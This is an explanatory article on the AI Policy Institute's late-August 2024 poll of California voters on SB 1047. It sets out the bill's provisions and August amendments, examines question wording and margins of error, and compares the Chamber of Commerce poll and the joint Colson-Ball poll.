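# The AI Policy Institute's late-August 2024 poll of California voters on SB 1047

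## What was SB 1047, and how had it changed by late August 2024?

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes their models might cause. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the weeks before the veto, both supporters and opponents turned to opinion polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulating AI, published its third survey of Californians on the bill in late August and found that 70% supported it. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, released at about the same time, found 28% support.

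Each pollster had to summarize a long, technical bill in a few sentences, and Wiener rewrote parts of it in mid-August. To interpret the poll results, readers need to know what the bill contained and when.

### Whom the bill covered and what it required

The duties fell on developers of "covered models". Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company also counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on additional data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state department called the Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds were set by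 the statute and changed only with inflation. A company could not avoid the rules by moving its headquarters because, as Wiener pointed out, they would reach any business offering its services to Californians (Fortune, 2024).

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; or other comparably serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

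Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to state how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would apply, and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer still controlled. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cited that limit in response to critics who argued that the bill would prevent open-source models, whose developers give up control on release.

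The bill required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause or materially enable critical harm before releasing it, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 1 January 2026, each developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill protected employees who took safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner from retaliation, even if the model fell below the thresholds. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

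The Attorney General could bring a civil suit over any violation. The heaviest penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. It applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and the bill did not require harm to have happened first.

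### The amendments of 15 August

Much of that enforcement scheme was new. On 15 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the bill on the condition that it include a set of amendments from Wiener. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes each one. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so he explains the reasons for the changes as an advocate, but the bill's final text confirms the main changes.

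The most visible change was the removal of the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that earlier versions of the bill would have created. According to an analysis for the privacy committee of the California State Assembly, the division would have overseen the safety process. The amendments moved its three main tasks (updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) to the Government Operations Agency, and developers would now send their documents to the Attorney General. The bill kept a Board of Frontier Models to supervise the agency's work and expanded it from five members to nine. After 15 August it was therefore wrong to describe the bill as creating a Frontier Model Division, although it would still create a new state board.

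Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury that developers would have faced for false certifications of compliance. The certifications became "statements of compliance", and according to Calvin, the bill imposed no new criminal liability.

The legal standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Under the old wording, a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not cause a catastrophe. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, and it depends on whether the developer took the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in its position. The amended text listed four factors for a court to weigh, including the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

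Before the August amendments, the state could have sought large penalties from a developer whose precautions fell short, even if no harm had occurred. The amendments limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The state could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, though Calvin noted that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

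The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was the most important change for smaller companies and open-source developers. Anyone who spent less than that fine-tuning a covered model had no obligations under the bill, and no agency could lower the figure.

Other amendments loosened some requirements and tightened others. Wiener removed a rule on uniform pricing for cloud computing and AI models, and let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. The amendments also required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and turned the state's guidance for auditors into binding regulation.

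### Who had asked for the changes, and who was satisfied

Many of these changes originated in a letter that Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sent on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. The company said it did not support the bill but would if she and her colleagues amended it. Its main objection was that AI safety was too young a science for the state to prescribe methods and punish companies for departing from them before any damage occurred. Anthropic wanted the law to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes, and the quality of a company's protocol to count for or against it in court. It asked for the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury and the pricing rule to be removed, and all three were. It also proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever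 was greater. Wiener chose a flat $10 million, which is stricter for any model costing more than $100 million.

Other requests failed. The bill kept its checks on cloud customers and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to lengthen to 15 days. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener acknowledged that the package did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic". Calvin credited academics and open-source developers as well as industry, and the fine-tuning rules do address a concern shared well beyond one company.

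Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the new bill on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred, and it worried that the agency's binding rules for auditors might bring back some of the prescriptive regulation that the Frontier Model Division had represented. Supporters could fairly cite the letter as a favourable assessment from a company the bill would regulate, though it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

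On the same day OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, sent Wiener a letter opposing the amended bill, mainly over who should regulate. OpenAI argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter for federal agencies with the relevant expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener called the threat of departures a "tired argument" and, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI did name the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but it objected to a state running them and did not argue that the requirements themselves were bad.

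The amendments also failed to win over the bill's critics in Congress and the universities. Eight House Democrats from California had urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Four days later, in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, complained that the changes appeared to be "more about optics than substance" and served a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for academics and open-source developers (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

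### From the committee to the governor's desk

The Senate had first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. The remaining steps, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists them, crowded into the last weeks of the session:

| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with amendments, 11–3 |
| 19 August | The amendments enter the bill's text |
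| 22 August | The Assembly amends the text again |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The legislature presents the bill to Newsom |

The Senate had to vote again because both houses must pass the same text, and the Assembly's version differed from the one senators had approved in May. Sources differ slightly on the Assembly tally. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49–15, while the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes.

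After both houses agreed on the bill, Newsom could sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. A client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024), gave his deadline as 30 September. He had not publicly taken a position, and his spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times only that he would judge the bill "on its merits". For the next month, the campaign over SB 1047 was aimed at one elected politician, so evidence about what voters wanted was an obvious thing to show him. Senator Scott Wiener's office was already citing such evidence, writing in its press release on final passage, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support".

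### AIPI and how its polls work

AIPI was a leading source of such polling. Daniel Colson, its executive director, founded it to press for oversight of AI that would reduce catastrophic risks, and it is open about using surveys for that purpose. In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, a press release about a later survey, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill this role. It also described its mission as channelling Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". An organisation with that aim has a motive to ask questions that bring out support, just as a business lobby has a motive to bring out opposition. The wording of each question therefore deserves as much attention as the overall percentage published for it.

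The same release, on the Joint poll of 13–14 September, shows how AIPI conducts a survey. Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI questioned 1,018 likely California voters through online panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys on the web. Panel members are not a random sample of the electorate, so AIPI weighted the answers by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result. Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the electorate on the chosen traits. Suppose graduates make up 40% of voters but 50% of respondents. Each graduate then counts as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2. If 60% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates back a bill, weighting moves support from 65% to 66%. Weighting corrects only for the chosen traits, so an error remains if panel members differ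 from other voters in some other way, such as their interest in technology.

AIPI gave the margin of error as ±3.5 percentage points, which allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, the conventional 95% margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 3.1 points for 1,018 respondents. Weighting makes a sample less precise, which would account for a somewhat larger figure. Subgroups have wider margins, about 5 points for a third of the sample even before weighting. With an online panel, the calculation also assumes that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample, which no formula can guarantee. The margin does not allow for the effect of question wording. A gap like the one between 70% and 28% is far too wide for sampling chance to explain.

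## What did the AI Policy Institute ask California voters, and what did they answer?

AIPI released the poll on 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047. AIPI reported that 70% of California voters supported the bill, and that voters would blame Governor Newsom if he vetoed it and an AI catastrophe followed. Coverage from the time fits only the 28 August release date, though some later accounts give 16 August. In *Newsom’s scaled-back surrogate role*, that day's edition of Politico's California newsletter, Gardiner and Korte (2024) wrote that AIPI was "out with a survey today". The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, called the poll "just-released" on the same day.

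The margin of error was about 4.2 points, which puts support between 65.8% and 74.2% if sampling is the only source of error. Neither publication gave the shares of voters who opposed the bill or were unsure, the results by party, the number of respondents or the dates of the interviews. Since 70% supported the bill, opposition cannot have exceeded 30%. AIPI must have questioned more than 500 people, because even a simple random sample needs about 540 to reach a margin of 4.2 points, and weighting raises the number required.

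AIPI's two earlier polls are much better documented, and they supply most of the evidence on how it questioned voters about the bill.

### What respondents heard before they answered

On 9 July, AIPI polled 1,000 Californians through web panels. The full results are in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The main question began by describing a proposed law that would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm "and they did not take appropriate precautions".

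Respondents then heard arguments from both sides. Supporters warned that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and said California had to make sure developers took precautions. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, its supporters were fearmongering, and needless red tape would push companies out of the state. They also worried that small and open-source developers would suffer most. Respondents could support the bill, oppose it, or say they were not sure.

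The late-August question opened with exactly the same sentence as the July question. The American Prospect printed that sentence in full but not the arguments that followed it. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that the question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", so respondents evidently heard something from each side, but AIPI may have changed the arguments since July. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, the release announcing the early-August results, summarizes the bill in similar terms and repeats several of the July arguments without giving the main question in full. The wording was therefore probably similar in all three polls, though only the opening sentences of the July and late-August questions are known to match.

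### Did support rise?

| | July poll | Early-August poll | Late-August poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9 July | 4–5 August | not reported |
| Respondents | 1,000 | 1,000 | not reported |
| Support | 59% | 65% | 70% |
| Oppose | 20% | 25% | not reported |
| Not sure | 22% | about 10% | not reported |
| Support among Democrats | 71% | 72% | not reported |
| Support among independents | 51% | 62% | not reported |
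| Support among Republicans | 44% | 57% | not reported |
| Margin of error | ±5.2 | ±4.9 | ±4.2 |

The figure of about 10% unsure in early August is what remains after subtracting support and opposition from 100%.

Supporters of the bill saw a trend in these numbers. In an October article for The Guardian, Garrison Lovely, who had also written the American Prospect piece, said that support in statewide polls "rose over time". AIPI's figures of 59%, 65% and 70% do climb, but each has its own sampling error, and a comparison between two polls inherits the error of both. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin on a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

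- From July to late August, support rose 11 points. The margin on that change is √(5.2² + 4.2²), or about 6.7 points.
- From July to early August, support rose 6 points, against a margin of about 7.1.
- From early to late August, it rose 5 points, against a margin of about 6.5.

Sampling chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although it could explain either step alone. These margins are wide for polls of this size. If weighting is the reason, the July sample was only as precise as a random sample of about 355 people.

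A rise in support too large to be sampling error could still come from a change in who answered or how AIPI asked. Between July and early August, opposition also rose, by 5 points, while the unsure share fell by more than half. Among people who gave an opinion, support went from 75% in July to 72% in early August.

Answers on individual provisions moved in a similar way. Support for safety measures, cybersecurity protections, emergency shutdown and liability for catastrophic harm ranged from 70% to 74% in July and from 80% to 83% in early August. Each provision gained 9 or 10 points in less than four weeks. Californians may have become more supportive of all four, but a different mix of panel members or a change in how AIPI offered the "not sure" option could also have produced these gains.

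The opposition figure for the last poll, in late August, is unavailable, so support among people with an opinion can only be estimated. If 25% opposed the bill, as in early August, that support was 74%, almost exactly the July level. If 20% opposed it, support was 78%. The Joint poll in mid-September put overall support at 62%, according to AIPI, but its question was worded differently, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

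The July poll shows a large gap between the parties, with Democrats backing the bill by 71% to 10% and Republicans by 44% to 33%. Republican support rose by an apparent 13 points between July and early August, while Democratic support barely moved, but the Republican rise could be sampling error. If Republicans made up a quarter of each sample, the margin of error for them would be about 10 points in each poll and about 14 points for the change between polls.

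Support varied far less by age and sex. In the Future of Life Institute's July breakdowns, support was 60% among women, 57% among men, and between 56% and 60% in every age group. It was somewhat higher among graduates (63%) than among other respondents (56%).

The AI Policy Institute's July press release, *New Poll*, emphasized that 64% of tech workers supported the bill and 17% opposed it. This is evidence that the industry's workforce was not united in opposition, but the group was small. In the July results, support for the proposed Frontier Model Division was 71% among tech workers, 51% among everyone else and 53% overall, which implies that tech workers were about a tenth of the weighted sample. The margin of error for a group that size is roughly 16 points, too large to establish that tech workers were more favourable than other Californians, 58% of whom supported the bill. The release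 also said support was "even higher" among independents, at 51%, but that is lower than the overall 59%.

### What "after the amendments" can mean

AIPI published the 70% figure 13 days after the Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved Wiener's amendments, but the interviews may have taken place before that vote. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) appeared on 23 July, two weeks after AIPI interviewed its July respondents. The same delay in August would put the interviews on about the 14th, the day before the committee vote. But AIPI released its early-August results within two days of the interviews, so it is just as possible that the later interviews followed the amendments.

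Even if every interview took place after the committee vote, respondents heard a description that mentioned none of the changes. AIPI had used the same sentence in July, when the bill still contained most of what Wiener later removed. Respondents in both polls judged an idea common to the two versions, that AI companies should test their models and be liable for catastrophes they had failed to guard against. If anything, the sentence suited the amended bill better, because it referred to liability for harm that had happened, while the July bill would also have let the state seek large penalties before any harm.

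AIPI did put some of the changes to voters in early August, when they were still proposals from Anthropic and other critics. Respondents heard arguments on both sides of each one and preferred the stricter version every time:

| Issue in the early-August poll | Preferred the stricter version | Preferred the looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | 56% would keep it | 16% would remove it |
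| Timing of enforcement | 69% wanted standards enforced before harm | 17% wanted liability only after catastrophic harm |
| Published safety protocols | 51% would not let companies redact them | 25% would allow redactions |
| The bill as a whole | 55% would not moderate it | 23% would make it less strict |

AIPI presented these answers as a rejection of Anthropic's proposals. Colson claimed an "undeniable public mandate" for the version tech companies had not yet changed. Less than two weeks after those interviews, Wiener accepted amendments that removed the division, allowed redactions and limited penalties before harm occurred. Reading the early-August answers as a mandate for the original bill is inconsistent with treating the 70% as approval of the amendments. Voters may have preferred the original and still wanted the amended bill more than no bill, or they may not have known that anything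 had changed.

People can also disagree about how far the amendments departed from what those voters wanted. Anthropic had called the new text a halfway version, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, estimated in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that the company got at least 75% of what it asked for, weighted by importance. The amended bill still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred, so voters who wanted standards enforced early lost only part of what they wanted.

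The early-August preferences also may not have been firm. In the July poll, the Frontier Model Division had the lowest support of the eight provisions, with 53% in favor, 13% against and 34% unsure. In early August, 28% still took no side on whether to keep it. Few respondents had probably heard of the division before AIPI asked about it. AIPI could have measured how the amendments affected support by describing the original bill to a random half of its respondents and the amended bill to the other half, but the published accounts mention no such test.

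### Sign, veto or blame

The clearest figures on what voters wanted Newsom to do come from July, when AIPI asked whether he should sign or veto SB 1047 if the legislature passed it. Of the voters polled, 52% said sign, 14% said veto and 34% were not sure. Democrats favoured signing by 66% to 7%, independents by 40% to 13% and Republicans by 38% to 28%.

In the same poll, 59% supported the bill and 22% were unsure. More people were unsure about signing, even though that question came near the end of the survey, after respondents had heard a description of the bill, answered questions on eight of its provisions and gone through the arguments for and against it twice. The sign-or-veto question itself referred only to "the AI regulation bill, Senate Bill 1047". Some people evidently liked the policy when it was described to them but had no firm view about the bill. Others may have supported the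 idea without feeling qualified to advise the governor. Support was even weaker on a similar question about state legislators, where 47% wanted their representatives to vote for the bill, 15% wanted them to vote against it and 38% were unsure.

The late-August poll shifted the emphasis from what Newsom should do to what voters would think of him afterwards. Gardiner and Korte reported that voters would blame him if he vetoed the bill and an AI catastrophe then happened, but they gave no percentage. AIPI's headline put both support for the bill and blame for Newsom under the phrase "7 in 10 Californians", which could suggest that 70% would blame him. The published accounts confirm 70% only for support, and they give no new figure for whether he should sign or veto the bill.

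The blame question asked people to imagine a veto followed by a disaster. Agreeing that Newsom would deserve blame in that case does not show that a respondent expected a catastrophe or would hold a veto against him if none occurred. The scenario also encourages people to connect the veto to the disaster. But SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, and a catastrophe could come from a smaller model or from a developer that had complied with every requirement. Respondents had to answer without knowing how the disaster had happened or whether the bill could have prevented it, which voters would learn after a real one.

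Signing the bill, like vetoing it, carried political risks for Newsom, because AI companies might leave the state or a catastrophe might happen anyway. For balance, AIPI should also have asked whether voters would blame him in those cases, and neither Politico nor The American Prospect reported that it did. AIPI's July survey mentioned the economic risk in the opponents' arguments and in a separate question on whether California should lead on regulating AI or avoid harsh rules that might drive companies away. Voters chose leading by 57% to 16%, but that question was about which policy they preferred, not whom they would blame if companies left.

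The July poll also measured electoral consequences more directly, although for state representatives and not the governor. Asked how a representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote, 38% of respondents said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, 16% said it would make them more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference.

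## Why did a poll for the bill's opponents find the opposite?

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed SB 1047, commissioned a poll from Bold Decision, which interviewed 1,005 likely November voters in California online from 9 to 12 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%.

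AIPI's early-August poll is a better comparison than its late-August one because AIPI finished interviewing four days before Bold Decision started, and both firms asked about the bill before Wiener's August amendments. AIPI found 65% support, 37 points more than the Chamber poll. Sampling error could account for about 6 of those points. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed within a week. Polling likely voters does not explain the gap either, since the Joint poll also did so and found 62% support. The two firms may have used different online panels, but what respondents read about the bill differed much more than the samples are known to have differed.

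The Chamber poll's margin of error, ±3.09 points, is smaller than any of AIPI's. That figure is exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,005 people, with no allowance for weighting or for the use of an online sample, so the smaller margin doesn't mean the poll is more precise.

### The Chamber's description, clause by clause

Before reaching the bill, respondents read that California had long been a global leader in high technology and that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Bold Decision attributed the estimate to unnamed "experts". California had roughly 18 million payroll jobs in 2024, so adding 11 million would have meant growth of about 60%. The firm then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% answered "very" or "somewhat" important.

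The next question was about SB 1047. Respondents first read that the bill would create a new state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill still included a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, during the interviews, but the question exaggerated its power over how companies develop models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the bill set general requirements and left developers to design the details of their own safety protocols.

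Respondents then read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". This is the least accurate part of the description. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that spends that much on computing power for one model is not a small startup. Brookings calls the claim that the bill applied directly to startups and small businesses potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. Fines of tens of millions of dollars were possible, since a repeat violation could cost up to $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The Chamber had slightly better grounds for concern about companies that adapt other developers' models, because Wiener added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning only after the interviews.

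The Chamber's phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" was a hostile exaggeration of a complaint about the bill's penalties. To collect a fine, the Attorney General would have had to sue over a breach of the statute, but under the version that existed during the interviews, a developer could face large penalties before anyone had suffered harm. Dean Ball, the critic who later helped to write the Joint poll, discussed this problem after the veto on a Lawfare podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues. He recalled Anthropic's objection that developers could incur significant liability for violating the required process "in some small way".

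Bold Decision ended its description by telling respondents that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could drive companies out of California, "taking investment and jobs away". Opponents did make this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that OpenAI had repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren about companies leaving, though he called her claim unsubstantiated. Researchers at leading AI companies were more dismissive when they spoke to The American Prospect, and one called the idea of an exodus "complete nonsense". A pollster can still fairly include a disputed argument if respondents also hear the other side, as they did when AIPI put the same warning to voters in July. But Bold Decision gave no argument in the bill's favour, and it had just told respondents how much investment and how many jobs were at stake.

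The description also left out safety tests and the harms the bill was supposed to prevent, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents could weigh the bill's possible drawbacks only against benefits they already knew about or could guess. Bold Decision then asked them to answer "given everything you just read", which made them even less likely to draw on anything else.

Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047, so the pollster's description may have supplied most of the information behind their answers. In the same survey, 87% said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence, but that is a much broader subject than one state bill. Neither Bold Decision's published questions nor AIPI's July survey covered how much people had heard about SB 1047.

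Rosenblatt also wrote that likely voters expressed "great concern" that legislation such as SB 1047 might hold back innovation and damage jobs. None of the five published questions was about that concern. Respondents had read the claim about jobs in Bold Decision's description, and those who opposed the bill may or may not have done so because they believed it.

### Was it a push poll?

The Chamber publicised the result about two weeks after the interviews, just before the legislature's final votes. By then Wiener had amended the bill, which made the poll's description of it less accurate than it had been during the interviews. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber got the numbers into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results.

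Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California co-sponsored SB 1047, told The American Prospect that the poll was "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both had an interest in discrediting the poll, but a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill also called the question "really badly biased". Olle and the strategist each pointed out that even this wording had not produced a majority against the bill.

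Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. That is a reasonable defence of the references to fines and a new state office, but not of "small startup companies", which the cost threshold excluded, or "burdensome", which is an opponent's opinion of the bill. Even accurate phrases can mislead if the pollster selects only the unattractive ones.

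Bold Decision's survey was not, however, a push poll in the strict sense. A push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers pretend to conduct a survey to spread a message to as many voters as possible, often with no interest in the answers. Bold Decision questioned about a thousand people, recorded their answers and published percentages. Persuading a thousand Californians would have achieved nothing, because SB 1047 was not on the ballot. The Chamber hoped to influence the politicians who would see the result.

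The poll is closer to a message test, in which a campaign measures how people react to its arguments. It usefully shows that 46% opposed SB 1047 after hearing the case against it and nothing in its favour. The Chamber misused that result by presenting it as a measure of what Californians thought of the bill.

### AIPI's wording under the same test

AIPI's questions were fairer, but they were also slanted. AIPI described the bill as making developers liable for catastrophic harm only if they "did not take appropriate precautions". That is hard to object to, because a developer who neglected appropriate precautions sounds guilty by definition. The dispute over SB 1047 was largely about who would decide which precautions were appropriate. On the Lawfare podcast, Ball argued that AI was advancing so fast that it was very hard to know what "reasonable care" would mean in practice. He had the same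 doubt about when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster.

The phrase also came from one side of the argument. In the full July question, which the Future of Life Institute published, supporters say that California must ensure developers are taking "appropriate safety precautions". So AIPI used almost the same words in its neutral description and in the case for the bill.

The description mentioned safety tests and liability but no costs, leaving out the annual audits, the new state office, the checks on cloud customers and the possibility of fines before any harm. Respondents heard about costs only as the opinion of opponents. AIPI did let opponents make a case, which the Chamber never did for supporters. But it also had opponents accuse the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which attacks their motives and makes opponents sound evasive. A critic could have argued that the catastrophes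 were speculative, or that Congress should deal with them, without insulting anyone.

The AI Policy Institute says the early-August poll still included the accusation, but it is unconfirmed whether the late-August poll that produced the 70% figure did too.

AIPI described the companies covered as those that "develop advanced AI" and did not mention the $100 million threshold. This omission probably lowered support for the bill in its poll, because some people who worried about small developers might have supported the bill if they had known about the threshold.

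Opponents seem to have objected mainly to who was behind the supportive polls. The Guardian reported that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of them, and that opponents therefore dismissed them as biased. When AIPI announced the Joint poll, it acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" without describing it. Ball's complaints about particular questions are not on record, but the changes he and Colson made give some idea of what he thought was missing.

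### "Neutral" and "not sure"

The two pollsters also offered respondents different answers. Bold Decision used a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neutral" in the middle. AIPI offered support, oppose and "not sure" in July. Seeing equal merit on both sides of a bill, which makes someone neutral, is different from not understanding it. The Chamber's published scale had no option for people who did not know, so some of them presumably chose "neutral" and others may have picked a side.

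This could have changed the percentages by several points, but it cannot explain the reversal. If all the neutral respondents in the Chamber poll had supported the bill, support would have been 54%, which is 11 points below AIPI's early-August figure. Among people who took a side, 38% supported the bill in the Chamber poll, compared with 72% in AIPI's early-August poll.

### The joint poll

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the bill's supporters' point of view, called Colson and Ball's September poll an "adversarial collaboration", meaning a test that people who disagree design together so that neither side can dismiss the result as rigged. It is the best available check on the earlier polls, although it is not a compromise between AIPI and the Chamber. Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, opposed the bill for his own reasons but approved of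 parts of it. On the podcast he called publishing safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry".

The new description was drier and more complete than AIPI's earlier one. Respondents read that the bill would require developers of large AI models to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. They also read that it would create a new state board to regulate the models and let the Attorney General sue over violations. The phrase "appropriate precautions" no longer appeared in the description, nor did "fear mongering" in the opponents' case. Opponents now argued that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and safety research.

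That was close to Ball's own view. He said on the podcast that he found it very hard to imagine how SB 1047 could be compatible with open-source versions of the much more capable models he expected in three or four years. The supporters' argument was again about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but this time it came after the opponents' argument.

The description still contained some inaccuracies. The phrase "certifying compliance" was out of date after the August amendments. The bill did create a new state board, with five members appointed by the governor and four by the legislature, but "regulate these AI models" suggests more direct control than the board's role of supervising another agency. Both phrases make the bill sound stricter than it was, so they are unlikely to have inflated support. The official title may have raised support a little, since respondents read that they were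 judging the "Safe and Secure Innovation" act.

Of the 1,018 likely voters who answered, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Two further questions tested how well that support held up when respondents considered more arguments, and then a list of prominent people and organisations on each side:

| Question in the Joint poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
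| Support or oppose the bill | 62–25 | 68% support | 58% support | 53% support |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after fuller arguments | 54–28 | 61–24 | not reported | 46–35 |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, with names listed | 48–33 | 50–32 | 45–28 | 47–38 |

In the second question, according to AIPI, opponents also said that the law should deal with current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. In the third, the bill's backers included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large labour union. The critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors. They warned of burdensome requirements, vague language and harm to smaller companies, a case much closer to the Chamber's.

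The bill's side led every time, but its lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Voters can agree with one side's arguments without sharing its position on the bill, so the decline does not prove that 14% of voters changed their minds. The party results suggest that naming supporters and opponents of the bill had some effect. Between the second question and the third, the share of Democrats on the bill's side fell by 11 points, while the share of Republicans hardly changed. Democrats had just learned that Pelosi and Breed were against the bill and Musk was for it. But the critics' arguments also changed between the two questions, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

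The arguments question best indicates how much AIPI's earlier version of the opposing case mattered. In July, 57% agreed most with supporters and 16% with opponents. In early August, the split was 70% to 16%. With the case Ball helped write, the opponents' share rose to 28%, still a minority. That 12-point increase exceeds the margin of error of about 6 points, so AIPI had apparently given opponents a weaker case than they could have made themselves.

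Colson and Ball also asked about the central disagreement over open source. Asked which of two risks worried them more, 54% of respondents chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% chose power becoming concentrated in Big Tech and its closed models.

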